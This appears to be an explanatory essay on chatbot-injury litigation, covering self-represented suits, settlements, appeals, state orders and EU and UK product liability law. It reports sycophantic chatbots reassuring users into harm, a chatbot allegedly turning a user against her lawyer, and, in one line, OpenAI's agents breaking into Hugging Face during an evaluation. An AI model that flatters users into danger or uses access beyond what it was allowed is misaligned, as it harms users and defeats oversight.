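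This leniency applies to how a claimant words a complaint. If Keller wrote that the chatbot "betrayed my trust about my pills", a federal judge could read that as an allegation of negligence, but would not invent the date she stopped taking them. Pierga notes that courts expect self-represented people to meet deadlines and follow procedure just as lawyers must. Hebert may get even less help than Keller would, because he sued in California state court. Judges there read every complaint fairly generously, but the state's highest court said in 1994 that representing oneself is no ground for exceptionally lenient treatment.

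Money is the easiest obstacle for a court to remove at the start. Filing a civil suit costs $405 in federal court and about $435 in California's courts, and both systems waive the fee for people who can't afford it. In California, a household income of up to twice the federal poverty line qualifies. A waiver does roughly what pauper status did for May Donoghue, but it doesn't pay for expert witnesses such as a stroke specialist. In federal court, a judge who grants a waiver must also dismiss the case at any point if the complaint states no valid claim, which can happen before the company has had to answer.

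People may generally represent only themselves, and this rule matters a great deal in suits over chatbots:

- **Children.** The Ninth Circuit held in 1997 that a parent cannot bring a child's case without a lawyer. The reasoning is that the claim belongs to the child, who should not lose it through a parent's mistakes.
- **Estates.** A relative who is not a lawyer usually cannot argue a case for an estate in which other people have a stake. Adam Raine's parents could have brought their own wrongful death claim by themselves, but a judge might well have required a lawyer for the claim they inherited from him.
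- **Classes.** A federal appeals court held in 1975 that a prisoner without a lawyer could not represent his fellow inmates in a class action. Hebert likewise can't sue for every user whom GPT-4o harmed.

The cases that juries would find most sympathetic are therefore often the ones that nobody can bring alone.

### Tam Hunt's suit in Hawaii

On 6 May 2025, exactly a year before Hebert, Tam Hunt sued OpenAI without outside counsel in federal court in Honolulu. Hunt is a public policy lawyer who had spent two years trying to get AI safety bills through the state legislature. He wanted an order keeping OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures, and did not say that ChatGPT had hurt him. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that these measures included restoring the company's promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing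 power to safety research.

In September 2025, Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered an injury or face one that is "certainly impending". Otake noted that Hunt alleged only that jobs "could" face disruption and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. She found that these harms would not affect him differently from his neighbours, and that his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. She added that banning one company would not remove the risks if its competitors stayed.

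She also told him not to expect a lenient reading. She cited *Erickson*, but that leniency does not apply to lawyers who represent themselves.

Hunt badly hurt his case by filing in federal court. He argued that the Hawaii Supreme Court lets people with expertise and long involvement in a public issue sue over it. Otake replied that federal courts apply a stricter test for standing. Had Hunt filed in state court, OpenAI could have tried to move the case to federal court, but it would then have had trouble arguing that he lacked standing there. A federal judge who finds no standing in a case moved from state court normally has to send it back instead of dismissing it.

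Judge Otake permanently dismissed one of the plaintiff's five claims because the state constitution's duty to protect natural resources binds the government, not private companies. She let him refile the other four. He filed a new complaint and asked for a restraining order against OpenAI, and she told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI answered that possible future harms are not an injury (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). No later ruling appears to have been published.

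Other self-represented claimants have lost faster. In *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026), a Vermont Superior Court judge took a day to deny three emergency motions from a man who wanted to stop OpenAI from altering its model.

### A passenger beats Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt, who uses the pronoun "they", asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said they could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. They flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, and applied within the week. The airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee conceded in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

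Moffatt took the claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, British Columbia's online small-claims body. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires proof of a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot said. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the company's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages. Interest and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

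Moffatt never mentioned negligent misrepresentation, but Rivers inferred from their account that this was their claim. He decided the case on the documents, without a hearing, and could consider evidence a court would exclude. Air Canada had an employee represent it instead of a lawyer. It relied on its contract terms without producing them. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

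A chatbot injury case would be very different from Moffatt's, which rested on a screenshot and some emails and needed no expert to explain why a promised discount might lead someone to buy a ticket. The tribunal can hear small claims only up to $5,000, according to Lerners, a Canadian law firm. Business Law Today points out that the ruling is not a court decision, so no judge in Canada or elsewhere has to follow it. It has become well known mainly because Air Canada's argument was so odd. Keller could cite it to argue that a company is responsible for its chatbot's advice, but an AI company would say that nobody should rely on a general-purpose model the way Moffatt relied on a customer-service bot that covered a single subject.

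### How often self-represented claimants win

In a 2018 *University of Chicago Law Review* article, Mitchell Levy examined how federal civil suits end, leaving out those brought by prisoners. In cases that ended in a judgment, claimants won about half the time when both sides had lawyers, but only about 4 per cent of the time when the claimant had none. Levy found no sign that courts' efforts to help claimants without lawyers, such as simpler forms and advice desks, had raised their win rate.

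Lawyers choose their clients, and that selection alone could produce Levy's figures, so we can't conclude from them that hiring a lawyer makes a claimant twelve times as likely to win. Suppose that having a lawyer makes no difference, and that of every 1,000 claims, 200 are strong and succeed half the time, while 800 are weak and succeed 3 per cent of the time. If lawyers take 180 of the strong claims and none of the weak ones, their clients win 50 per cent of their cases. The other 820 claimants win 34 cases, or about 4 per cent.

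The figures also leave out settlements. A represented claimant with a good case often settles, so the judgments do not reflect everything that lawyers achieve.

Assigning help at random is a better way to measure a lawyer's effect. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak did this in Massachusetts with people appealing over unemployment benefits. In results published in 2012, they found that an offer of help from Harvard law students did not make claimants significantly more likely to win, and it slowed their cases down. But many people who got no offer found help elsewhere, and the judges in those hearings ask the questions themselves, much as Rivers did for Moffatt. A claimant who has to find an expert on language models and get the evidence past *Sargon*, California's test for expert testimony, gets no such help from the judge.

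Selection also works differently in AI cases. A lawyer using the formula rejects small claims as well as weak ones, so a judge who assumes that a self-represented claimant has a weak case will sometimes be wrong. Keller's prospects are the same in the second and third rows of the table.

### Drafting with a chatbot

A claimant whom every firm has refused can now ask a language model to write the complaint. Some evidence suggests more people are suing alone. Bayles cites an analysis by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, which found 49 per cent more self-represented employment suits in 2025 than in 2024. How much of this AI caused is less clear. The National Center for State Courts found that self-represented contract cases in 28 states rose 21 per cent in 2022, but ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year. Total self-represented filings in those states were still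 below their pre-pandemic level in 2023.

Graciela Dela Torre's filings are the best-known example, because her former insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI over them. Bayles reports that she filed about four dozen documents in just over a year, and Pierga counts 21 motions and a subpoena among them. To argue that she could not be forced into arbitration, she cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal ruling on employee benefits. Nippon said the case existed only in her papers and the "mind" of ChatGPT, but the Illinois Supreme Court decided a case of that name in 2011, about people who had bought computers.

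Courts have punished such errors unevenly. A Missouri appeals court fined one self-represented litigant $10,000 for a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases, and a federal court in Michigan fined another $2,900. In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit imposed no penalty on a man it suspected of the same thing, but reminded people without lawyers that "accuracy and honesty matter". According to Law360, the Eleventh Circuit in May upheld the permanent dismissal of a credit-reporting suit after the claimant had ignored repeated warnings about AI errors and breaches of local rules. Lawyers make these mistakes too, and a federal judge reprimanded a former US attorney for them that spring.

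A model that looks up real cases could have caught the *Carr* mistake. It might not have helped Dela Torre much, because she had signed a settlement ending her disability claim, and ChatGPT had allegedly turned her against the lawyer who told her so. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that", and she doubts AI can do the same. Keller, who was hurt by a chatbot that kept agreeing with her, has particular reason to be careful about asking one whether she has a good case.

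The other side may also demand to see what a claimant asked a chatbot. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with the chatbot Claude were not confidential, partly because he had held them without his lawyer's involvement. Federal magistrate judges in Michigan and Colorado have since protected the AI material of people who represent themselves, treating it like a lawyer's preparatory notes. The Colorado judge also barred the claimant from uploading confidential documents to a chatbot. A similar order would make it harder to sue an AI company, because the claimant may receive thousands of pages of internal records and have nobody else to help read them. OpenAI's servers also hold whatever a claimant suing the company types into ChatGPT.

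David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, makes the best case for these tools. He thinks it is wrong to compare a chatbot only with a good lawyer, because the realistic alternative for many people is no help at all. That argument is persuasive for a tenant answering an eviction notice, but a product liability case also needs paid experts and years of work, which better drafting doesn't provide.

### From a lone claimant to a precedent

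People without lawyers filed half of all new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga, but their cases set few precedents. Many fail on a missed deadline or a missing fact, which leaves no question of general interest to decide. Appeals courts decide most of the others without oral argument, in short unpublished rulings that do not bind later judges. A panel also has good reason not to settle a new question when only one side has briefed it properly.

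The main exception is Clarence Gideon. Florida charged him in 1961 with breaking into a pool hall, and the trial judge refused to appoint a lawyer because the state provided them only in capital cases. Gideon defended himself and was sentenced to five years in prison. From there he wrote to the US Supreme Court, which took the case and appointed Abe Fortas, one of the best-known lawyers in Washington, to argue it. Twenty-two states filed a brief supporting Gideon. In 1963 the justices ruled unanimously that a state must provide a lawyer for any defendant who faces a serious charge and cannot afford one. Gideon was retried with a lawyer and acquitted.

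Civil claimants have no right to a court-appointed lawyer. A federal judge can ask a lawyer to represent them but cannot force the lawyer to agree. But some appeals courts run volunteer schemes. The Ninth Circuit selects self-represented appeals that raise substantial questions and finds lawyers to argue them.

A volunteer lawyer can help most on appeal when the case ended on a motion to dismiss, because the claimant has not yet needed an expert and a skilled lawyer can argue the law almost afresh. If a judge dismissed Hebert's product claims on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product, a volunteer could argue the appeal as well as any of the families' firms. But if he lost at trial because he had no expert, even a skilled lawyer could not add expert testimony on appeal.

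Campaign groups can help a claimant without representing them. A group that is not a party to the case can file a supporting brief that gives the judges history and case law a claimant without a lawyer has missed. TLPC's brief for Megan Garcia provided this kind of material, although she had lawyers. Courts generally won't let such a brief add new claims or facts.

Joining the coordinated proceeding is the most practical route for someone in Hebert's position. He may mind losing control more than other claimants would, because he is proud that "the legal theory is mine". But joining could solve his original problem, because a firm that can share costs across fifty other claims may now find his worth taking.

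### Should a weak claimant hold back?

Lawyers for the families might prefer that nobody sued without a lawyer, because the first judge to rule on a question often influences the next, and a company with good lawyers will cite an easy win for years. In Hunt's own case, for example, Otake supported her ruling with *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a California federal judge had dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity and told the claimants that "they are in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

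But a large law firm brought *Cousart*. Lawyers lose badly too, and a loss by a respected firm probably does more harm, because nobody can blame it on inexperience. Later claimants can easily distinguish a trial judge's ruling that turned on a missed deadline or an uninjured claimant. The serious risk is that an appeal court will publish a ruling that chatbots are not products after hearing a competent argument from only one side. Other claimants' lawyers can reduce that risk by watching for such appeals and offering to take them over, or by filing a brief.

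A lone claimant who waits could also lose the right to sue. California generally gives people two years from an injury to file. Hebert dates his from March 2025, so if he had waited for a stronger case to reach an appeals court, he could have started to lose his claims in the spring of 2027. The firms that turned him down were free to refuse, but they cannot reasonably ask him to give up his claim to protect their clients' cases.

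## From a favourable ruling to a binding rule

Suppose the judge in Ruth Keller's case rules that the chatbot is a product and that the First Amendment doesn't bar her claim. She would have won slightly more than Megan Garcia won in May 2025, but no other court would have to follow the ruling. She couldn't appeal to make it binding, because appeals courts generally hear appeals only from the side that lost. The company could appeal, or it could pay her to settle the case, which would leave the question without a binding answer.

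### How *Garcia* ended

Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026 cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms, AP reported.

The federal court in Florida dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise their settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Settlements for children can take longer because a judge may have to approve them. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that the Colorado agreements were signed but still awaiting approval at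 the end of July.

No appeals court reviewed Judge Conway's rulings on products and speech, and they remain only persuasive. She could have revised them at any time before final judgment. Defendants sometimes ask for an unfavourable ruling to be erased as part of a settlement. The Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that appeals courts should not normally erase a judgment just because the parties have settled, but trial judges have more latitude over their own rulings.

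### What a settlement is worth to the company

A company facing only one claim should pay no more than it expects to lose in court, plus the legal fees it saves. If it faces many claims, it should also consider what this case could do to the others. Leaving out legal fees, the most it should pay is:

expected damages + (chance of a bad precedent × added cost per claim × number of other claims)

In an invented example, a family has a 20 per cent chance of winning $8 million, so its claim costs the company $1.6 million on average. The company faces 200 similar claims, and an appeals ruling that chatbots are products would add $400,000 to the expected cost of each, or $80 million in all. If this case has a 5 per cent chance of producing that ruling, the risk adds $4 million to the case's expected cost. The company should therefore be willing to pay up to $5.6 million to settle, three and a half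 times the expected cost of the claim alone.

But an appeals court might rule for the company. The table is based on the assumption that a good precedent would save the company as much as a bad one would cost it.

| Chance of a good precedent | Expected damages | Risk of a bad precedent | Value of a possible good precedent | Most the company should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6 million | $4 million | $0 | $5.6 million |
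| 2% | $1.6 million | $4 million | $1.6 million | $4 million |
| 10% | $1.6 million | $4 million | $8 million | Nothing |

In the last row, the company would rather fight than settle for free, which is what Galanter meant by playing for rules.

The formula overstates the value of settling if another claimant will soon raise the same question, because the company has then paid only for a delay and might have to pay the premium again to the next family. Generous settlements can also attract new claims, which gives companies a reason to keep the amounts secret.

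Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Google or Character Technologies reasoned this way. Meta's decision to settle the first school district case is at least consistent with it. The company settled 25 days before the trial date, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026), while hundreds of other districts were waiting. Bad publicity and the cost of a trial could also explain the decision.

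### The client's money and the cause's judgment

An offer of $5 million now is much better for the hypothetical family than a one-in-five chance of $8 million in several years. If the family accepts, the other 200 claimants, who have no say in the decision, lose a 5 per cent chance of a ruling worth $80 million to them.

The lawyer has to accept the family's decision because, under California's professional rules, as in other states, the client decides whether to settle. The lawyer may explain what a judgment would do for other people, but can't turn down the offer on the client's behalf or use the fee agreement to gain a veto. A lawyer who settles for several clients as a group needs each one's informed written consent. The rules also stop a company from making the lawyer promise never to sue it again, so it can't use settlements to remove the most experienced lawyers for claimants from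 future cases one by one.

Derrick Bell, who had worked on school desegregation cases, described a similar conflict in *Serving Two Masters* (1976). He argued that civil rights lawyers kept pursuing racially balanced schools when many of the black parents they represented cared more about the quality of the teaching. A campaign group suing an AI company can reduce the problem by telling the client at the outset that it wants a precedent, but a client who agrees then may need the money from a settlement two years later.

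In its *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026), the children's online safety group Fairplay said it was pleased that the families had received "some small measure of justice" but that the settlement must not be the end. The families did not have to stop campaigning. Duffy reports that their lawyers, in a joint statement with Character.AI, said the families would continue their education and advocacy work.

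Parties can sometimes agree on most of the payment and still get a ruling. Ernest Fitzgerald lost his job with the US Air Force after telling Congress about cost overruns, and sued former president Richard Nixon. Nixon paid him $142,000 and agreed to pay another $28,000 if the Supreme Court rejected his claim to immunity. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) the Court held that the agreement left a real dispute, and ruled for Nixon. Keller could propose the same arrangement, but the company would accept only if it also wanted a ruling, probably because it expected to win.

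### Four routes to an appeals court

| Route | Who controls it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal after judgment | The losing side, which needs nobody's permission | Often a year or more after the judgment |
| Early appeal in federal court | The trial judge and the appeals court, which must both agree | Weeks or months for permission, then often a year or more |
| Writ in California | The appeals court, at either side's request | Often weeks for a refusal, a year or more for a full ruling |
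| Question certified to a state supreme court | The court that asks and the state court, which may refuse | Often a year or more, on top of the federal appeal |

**Appeal after judgment.** A claimant who loses at the start can get a precedent sooner than one who wins. If a judge dismissed Keller's whole case, she could appeal at once, before paying for any experts. The parents in *Lemmon*, the Snapchat case, got their Ninth Circuit precedent this way, less than a year after the final dismissal. If Keller defeated the motion to dismiss, she would have to go through a trial first. If she then won, she would get a precedent only if the company appealed, as Meta and YouTube have done in K.G.M.'s case.

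Even then, the parties might settle before the decision, or the judges might decide the appeal on a mistake in the jury instructions and never reach the product question. California's appeals courts leave most of their opinions unpublished, and lawyers generally can't cite those as authority. The state's supreme court can also "depublish" an opinion, which removes its authority without changing who won. Anyone may ask it to do so.

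The claimant may also lose the appeal, as four school districts did after Judge Kuhl dismissed their social media claims, according to Law360. Her decision did not bind other judges, but a published appeals ruling binds every trial judge in the state.

In July 2025 Judge Conway refused to let the defendants in *Garcia* appeal before trial. She said the case would go ahead even if they won the appeal, and that the Eleventh Circuit would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations (MLex, *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case*, 2025). She had already rejected four requests from outside groups to file briefs on whether to allow the appeal (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025).

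Garcia's side had opposed the appeal, telling Conway that the speech questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts" but would do little to advance the case, according to Mealey's *Family* (2025). Opposing the appeal was sensible for a client who had a favourable ruling and wanted a trial. But the case settled six months later, so the opposition also removed what turned out to be the only chance of a binding rule.

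FIRE wanted the appeal because it thought Conway was wrong, and the Eleventh Circuit might have agreed. The court would have had to decide before anyone had evidence of how Character Technologies trained its model. A broad ruling that a model's output is protected speech could have blocked suits in Florida, Georgia and Alabama for years.

In California, a writ (an appellate court's order requiring a trial judge to change a ruling) matters most for the coordinated ChatGPT cases. These were still before the San Francisco trial court when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026. If Judge Schulman let the product claims proceed, OpenAI could not appeal immediately, but it could ask the First Appellate District for a writ. The families could do the same if he rejected their product claims but kept the rest of the case.

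The appeals court refuses most of these petitions, usually without an opinion, and such a refusal sets no precedent. Schulman could make acceptance more likely by stating in his order that the ruling depends on a debatable question whose answer could shorten the litigation.

In the HIV drug litigation, another coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the trial judge refused to end the patients' negligence claim. Gilead challenged that ruling with a writ petition. The First District agreed with the patients in January 2024, but the California Supreme Court ruled for Gilead in 2026.

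**A certified question** lets a federal court get an authoritative answer on state law instead of predicting one. The California Supreme Court accepts such questions from federal appeals courts but not from federal trial judges. Judge Seeborg, who is hearing the suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's suicide, therefore can't ask it whether GPT-4o is a product. The Ninth Circuit could ask on appeal if the answer might decide the case and there were no controlling California precedent. The federal courts would still have to decide the First Amendment question themselves.

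In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman said that her husband had caught Covid-19 through his employer's carelessness and passed it on to her. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether employers owe workers' households a duty of care to prevent such infections. The court ruled in July 2023 that they do not. It accepted that the infections were foreseeable but rejected the duty largely because of the burden on employers and the courts. The ruling defeated every similar claim in California.

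The wording of the question therefore matters, though the state court may change it. Asking "Is a general-purpose chatbot a product?" could lead the court to give a single answer covering recipes, legal letters and medical advice. Keller would do better if the question were whether the lack of a warning in a chatbot app can be a design defect.

### Orders that bind one company

A state attorney general can seek changes in a company's conduct without having to weigh them against a family's need for money. Kentucky is seeking a permanent injunction against Character.AI, along with civil penalties and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. States also settle, but they can have a judge enter the agreed terms as a court order. A company that breaks the order risks being held in contempt.

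Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed an order of this kind against Meta on 26 August 2026 (PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*). It is far more detailed than a jury's verdict could be. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meta must limit teenagers' use at night, hide their like counts by default, and within a year distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data.

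The order also has gaps, as a negotiated deal is likely to. It doesn't address endless scrolling, the auditor's recommendations are not binding, and the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Bansal and Hendrix put the maximum payment at $17.1 billion, slightly below the $18 billion in other reports. About $5 billion of that depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. New Mexico's attorney general, who had taken Meta to trial instead, told Gioino that the deal falls short of what his state had already won (*Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, 2026).

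Meta admitted no wrongdoing when it asked the court to approve the terms, and a company can agree to more than a court could have imposed on it. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay therefore went too far when she told Bansal and Hendrix that by making this request, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design. The order is not a precedent against anyone else, and individuals and school districts can still sue Meta.

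Keller might benefit more from an order like this than from many precedents. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October complain about dangerous medical advice, among other things. A settlement could require a pharmacist warning for every user in those states without a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Keller lives in California, though, and the order would not compensate her for her stroke.

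### Changes made under threat of suit

Companies sometimes change their products before any court orders them to. In October 2025, with Garcia's case still pending, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. The families' lawyer, Matthew Bergman, called this "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Duffy reports that OpenAI has also added protections for young users since families sued it.

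Character.AI also faced pressure from outside the courts. Two US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors the day before the company's announcement. Several states were also investigating the company, but those investigations began after a 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The litigation therefore deserves some of the credit for that pressure too.

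Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, two days before the states filed a notice in the case, according to the dates in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states warned that the limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. The company planned to auction the platform on 1 December, together with private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. More than 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general had obtained a court-appointed monitor to review the sale of the data. No auction result appears to have been published by early December.

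Bankruptcy also affects private claimants and states differently. It automatically pauses most private suits against the company, and any family still waiting for settlement money would have to claim it alongside other creditors. A state can generally continue a suit to stop unlawful conduct, though it can't collect penalties in the ordinary way.

A precedent that chatbot apps are products would have applied to Character.AI's competitors and to anyone who bought the company. A buyer could still have dropped the age limit, but it would have known that another family could then sue for defective design.

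## What legislation settles that courts have not

In October 2024, the month Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, the European Union passed a law that classifies software as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text had 9 December, but a correction in May 2026 changed it.) Like *Greenman* in California, the directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Because it is a directive, each member country has to write the rules into its own law.

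### Keller's claim under the directive

Suppose Ruth Keller lived in an EU country that had done so, and that the company released her version of the chatbot in January 2027. She could avoid several disputes that might end her case in California.

| Question | California | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is a chatbot that runs on the company's computers a product? | Undecided | Yes, even if it is free |
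| Does purely psychological harm count? | Open to argument | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| Can the terms of use defeat the claim? | An arbitration clause can keep it out of court | They cannot limit or exclude liability |
| Does a general warning protect the company? | It may help | It cannot make an otherwise defective product safe |
| Does it matter that nobody programmed the reply? | Undecided | No; the maker answers for unexpected behaviour that causes harm |
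| Is a harmful reply faulty software or mere information? | Undecided | Undecided |

Keller's stroke is a physical injury, so the second row matters more to people like Paul Hebert, who says ChatGPT harmed him psychologically. Distress alone would not be enough, so he would need a medical diagnosis of harm that affected his general health and could require treatment.

If the company had launched the model in November 2026, the 1985 rules would apply unless it had since made a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and makes the product more dangerous. Companies update chatbots often, so some early cases may depend on whether an update created a new product.

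The company would still have defences. A court can reduce Keller's compensation because she stopped her medicine without asking a doctor. The company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. That would be difficult to prove if the defect is agreeableness, because in April 2025 OpenAI publicly withdrew a model for flattering its users.

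### Evidence and presumptions

American claimants can already demand a company's internal records. Claimants in many European countries have had much weaker rights to do so, which the directive strengthens. Once Keller has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents. If it fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

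The court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm. The European Union's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, and a chatbot that reassures a patient does not malfunction as visibly.

Once Keller has proved a defect, the court presumes causation if her injury is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Judges are supposed to decide this mainly from similar cases, which the first claimant won't have. She might therefore have to prove causation without the presumption, and in doing so make causation easier for later claimants to prove.

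Another presumption, which may suit her better, applies if technical or scientific complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove. She would then have to show only that the defect or the link was likely, and the company could try to rebut the presumption. The directive's recitals, introductory paragraphs that guide judges but do not bind them, give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

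That describes the question of why the chatbot's replies grew more reassuring, but not the question of whether Keller would have stopped taking her pills anyway, which is about her rather than the model. The directive also doesn't define "likely". Its recitals contrast the term with national standards that often require "a high degree of probability", so the easier European standard may end up close to the ordinary American one.

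### Faulty software or bad information

The dispute in the last row of the table is the one most likely to decide Keller's case. Recital 13 of the European Union directive lists AI systems as software, but it also states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The rules therefore do not cover the contents of an e-book. The recital gives no example involving text that software generates.

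The EU's Court of Justice had already taken a similar view of newspapers in *VI v Krone* (2021), holding that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian paper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours to treat rheumatic pain, when it should have said minutes. One reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction.

A chatbot company would compare Keller to that reader. The directive would not apply if an e-book had contained the same reassuring paragraph, and it seems odd for the words to become a product because a model wrote them.

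Keller could reply that her complaint is about how the software behaved. It allegedly gave her a different answer from the one it would have given a patient who wanted to keep taking the medicine. The recitals describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", and a chatbot's execution consists largely of producing text. They also treat a live supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of the product, although that data is information. If all chatbot output fell outside the directive, listing AI systems as products would do little for people injured by chatbots.

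Keller probably has the better argument about agreeableness, and the company probably has the better one about a simple factual error that every user receives. An unsure national judge could refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose interpretation would bind courts in all 27 member countries. One European test case could therefore settle a point that American claimants may have to argue state by state.

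### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

Some countries are not ready to apply the directive. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. If Keller lived in Vienna, she generally could not enforce the directive against a private company. An Austrian judge would have to interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed, and she might have a claim against the state for acting late.

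The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants get evidence about high-risk systems and connect a defendant's fault with what an AI system did. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The withdrawal affects claims for losses that the product directive leaves out, such as discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial harm. Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota company suing Google over false statements in an AI Overview, could not have used the product directive, because only natural persons can claim under it.

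Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to revive the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes. That is a weak argument for another law, because the product directive already treats AI software much like the charger. Her case for extending liability to testing and development is stronger, because the directive applies only once a company has put a product on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

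Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU's AI Act is enough. But the Act mainly regulates companies and does not give injured people a right to compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Italian member Brando Benifei discuss another gap, which is how to assign responsibility among the companies that build and adapt a system. The product directive assigns it for defective products by making the manufacturer and the maker of a faulty component liable together. If a pharmacy's app had misled Keller, she could sue both the pharmacy and the developer of the model inside the app.

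### The United Kingdom

For now, an English claimant would be worse off than a European one. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that strict liability typically covers AI only inside a tangible product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Keller would therefore have to prove negligence in England. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce also thought developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. That need not defeat her claim, because a stroke is a foreseeable result of stopping anti-clotting medicine.

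The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027. Its paper *Product liability* provisionally proposes to count software and AI systems as products, to presume a defect in some cases where evidence is exceptionally hard to get, and to create a new framework for psychiatric harm. The proposed definition of a product also includes the design features of social media platforms, which Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles refused to treat as products.

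Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory and compliance* gives October 2027 as the expected date of the final report, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. A claimant in Belfast may therefore have a strict liability claim over a chatbot years before one in Birmingham does.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

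The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. It defines these systems broadly, as software that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, decisions or actions. Injured people, the US attorney general and the states could sue developers in federal court. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Even if it passed, a company could still raise a First Amendment defense, which Congress cannot remove by statute.

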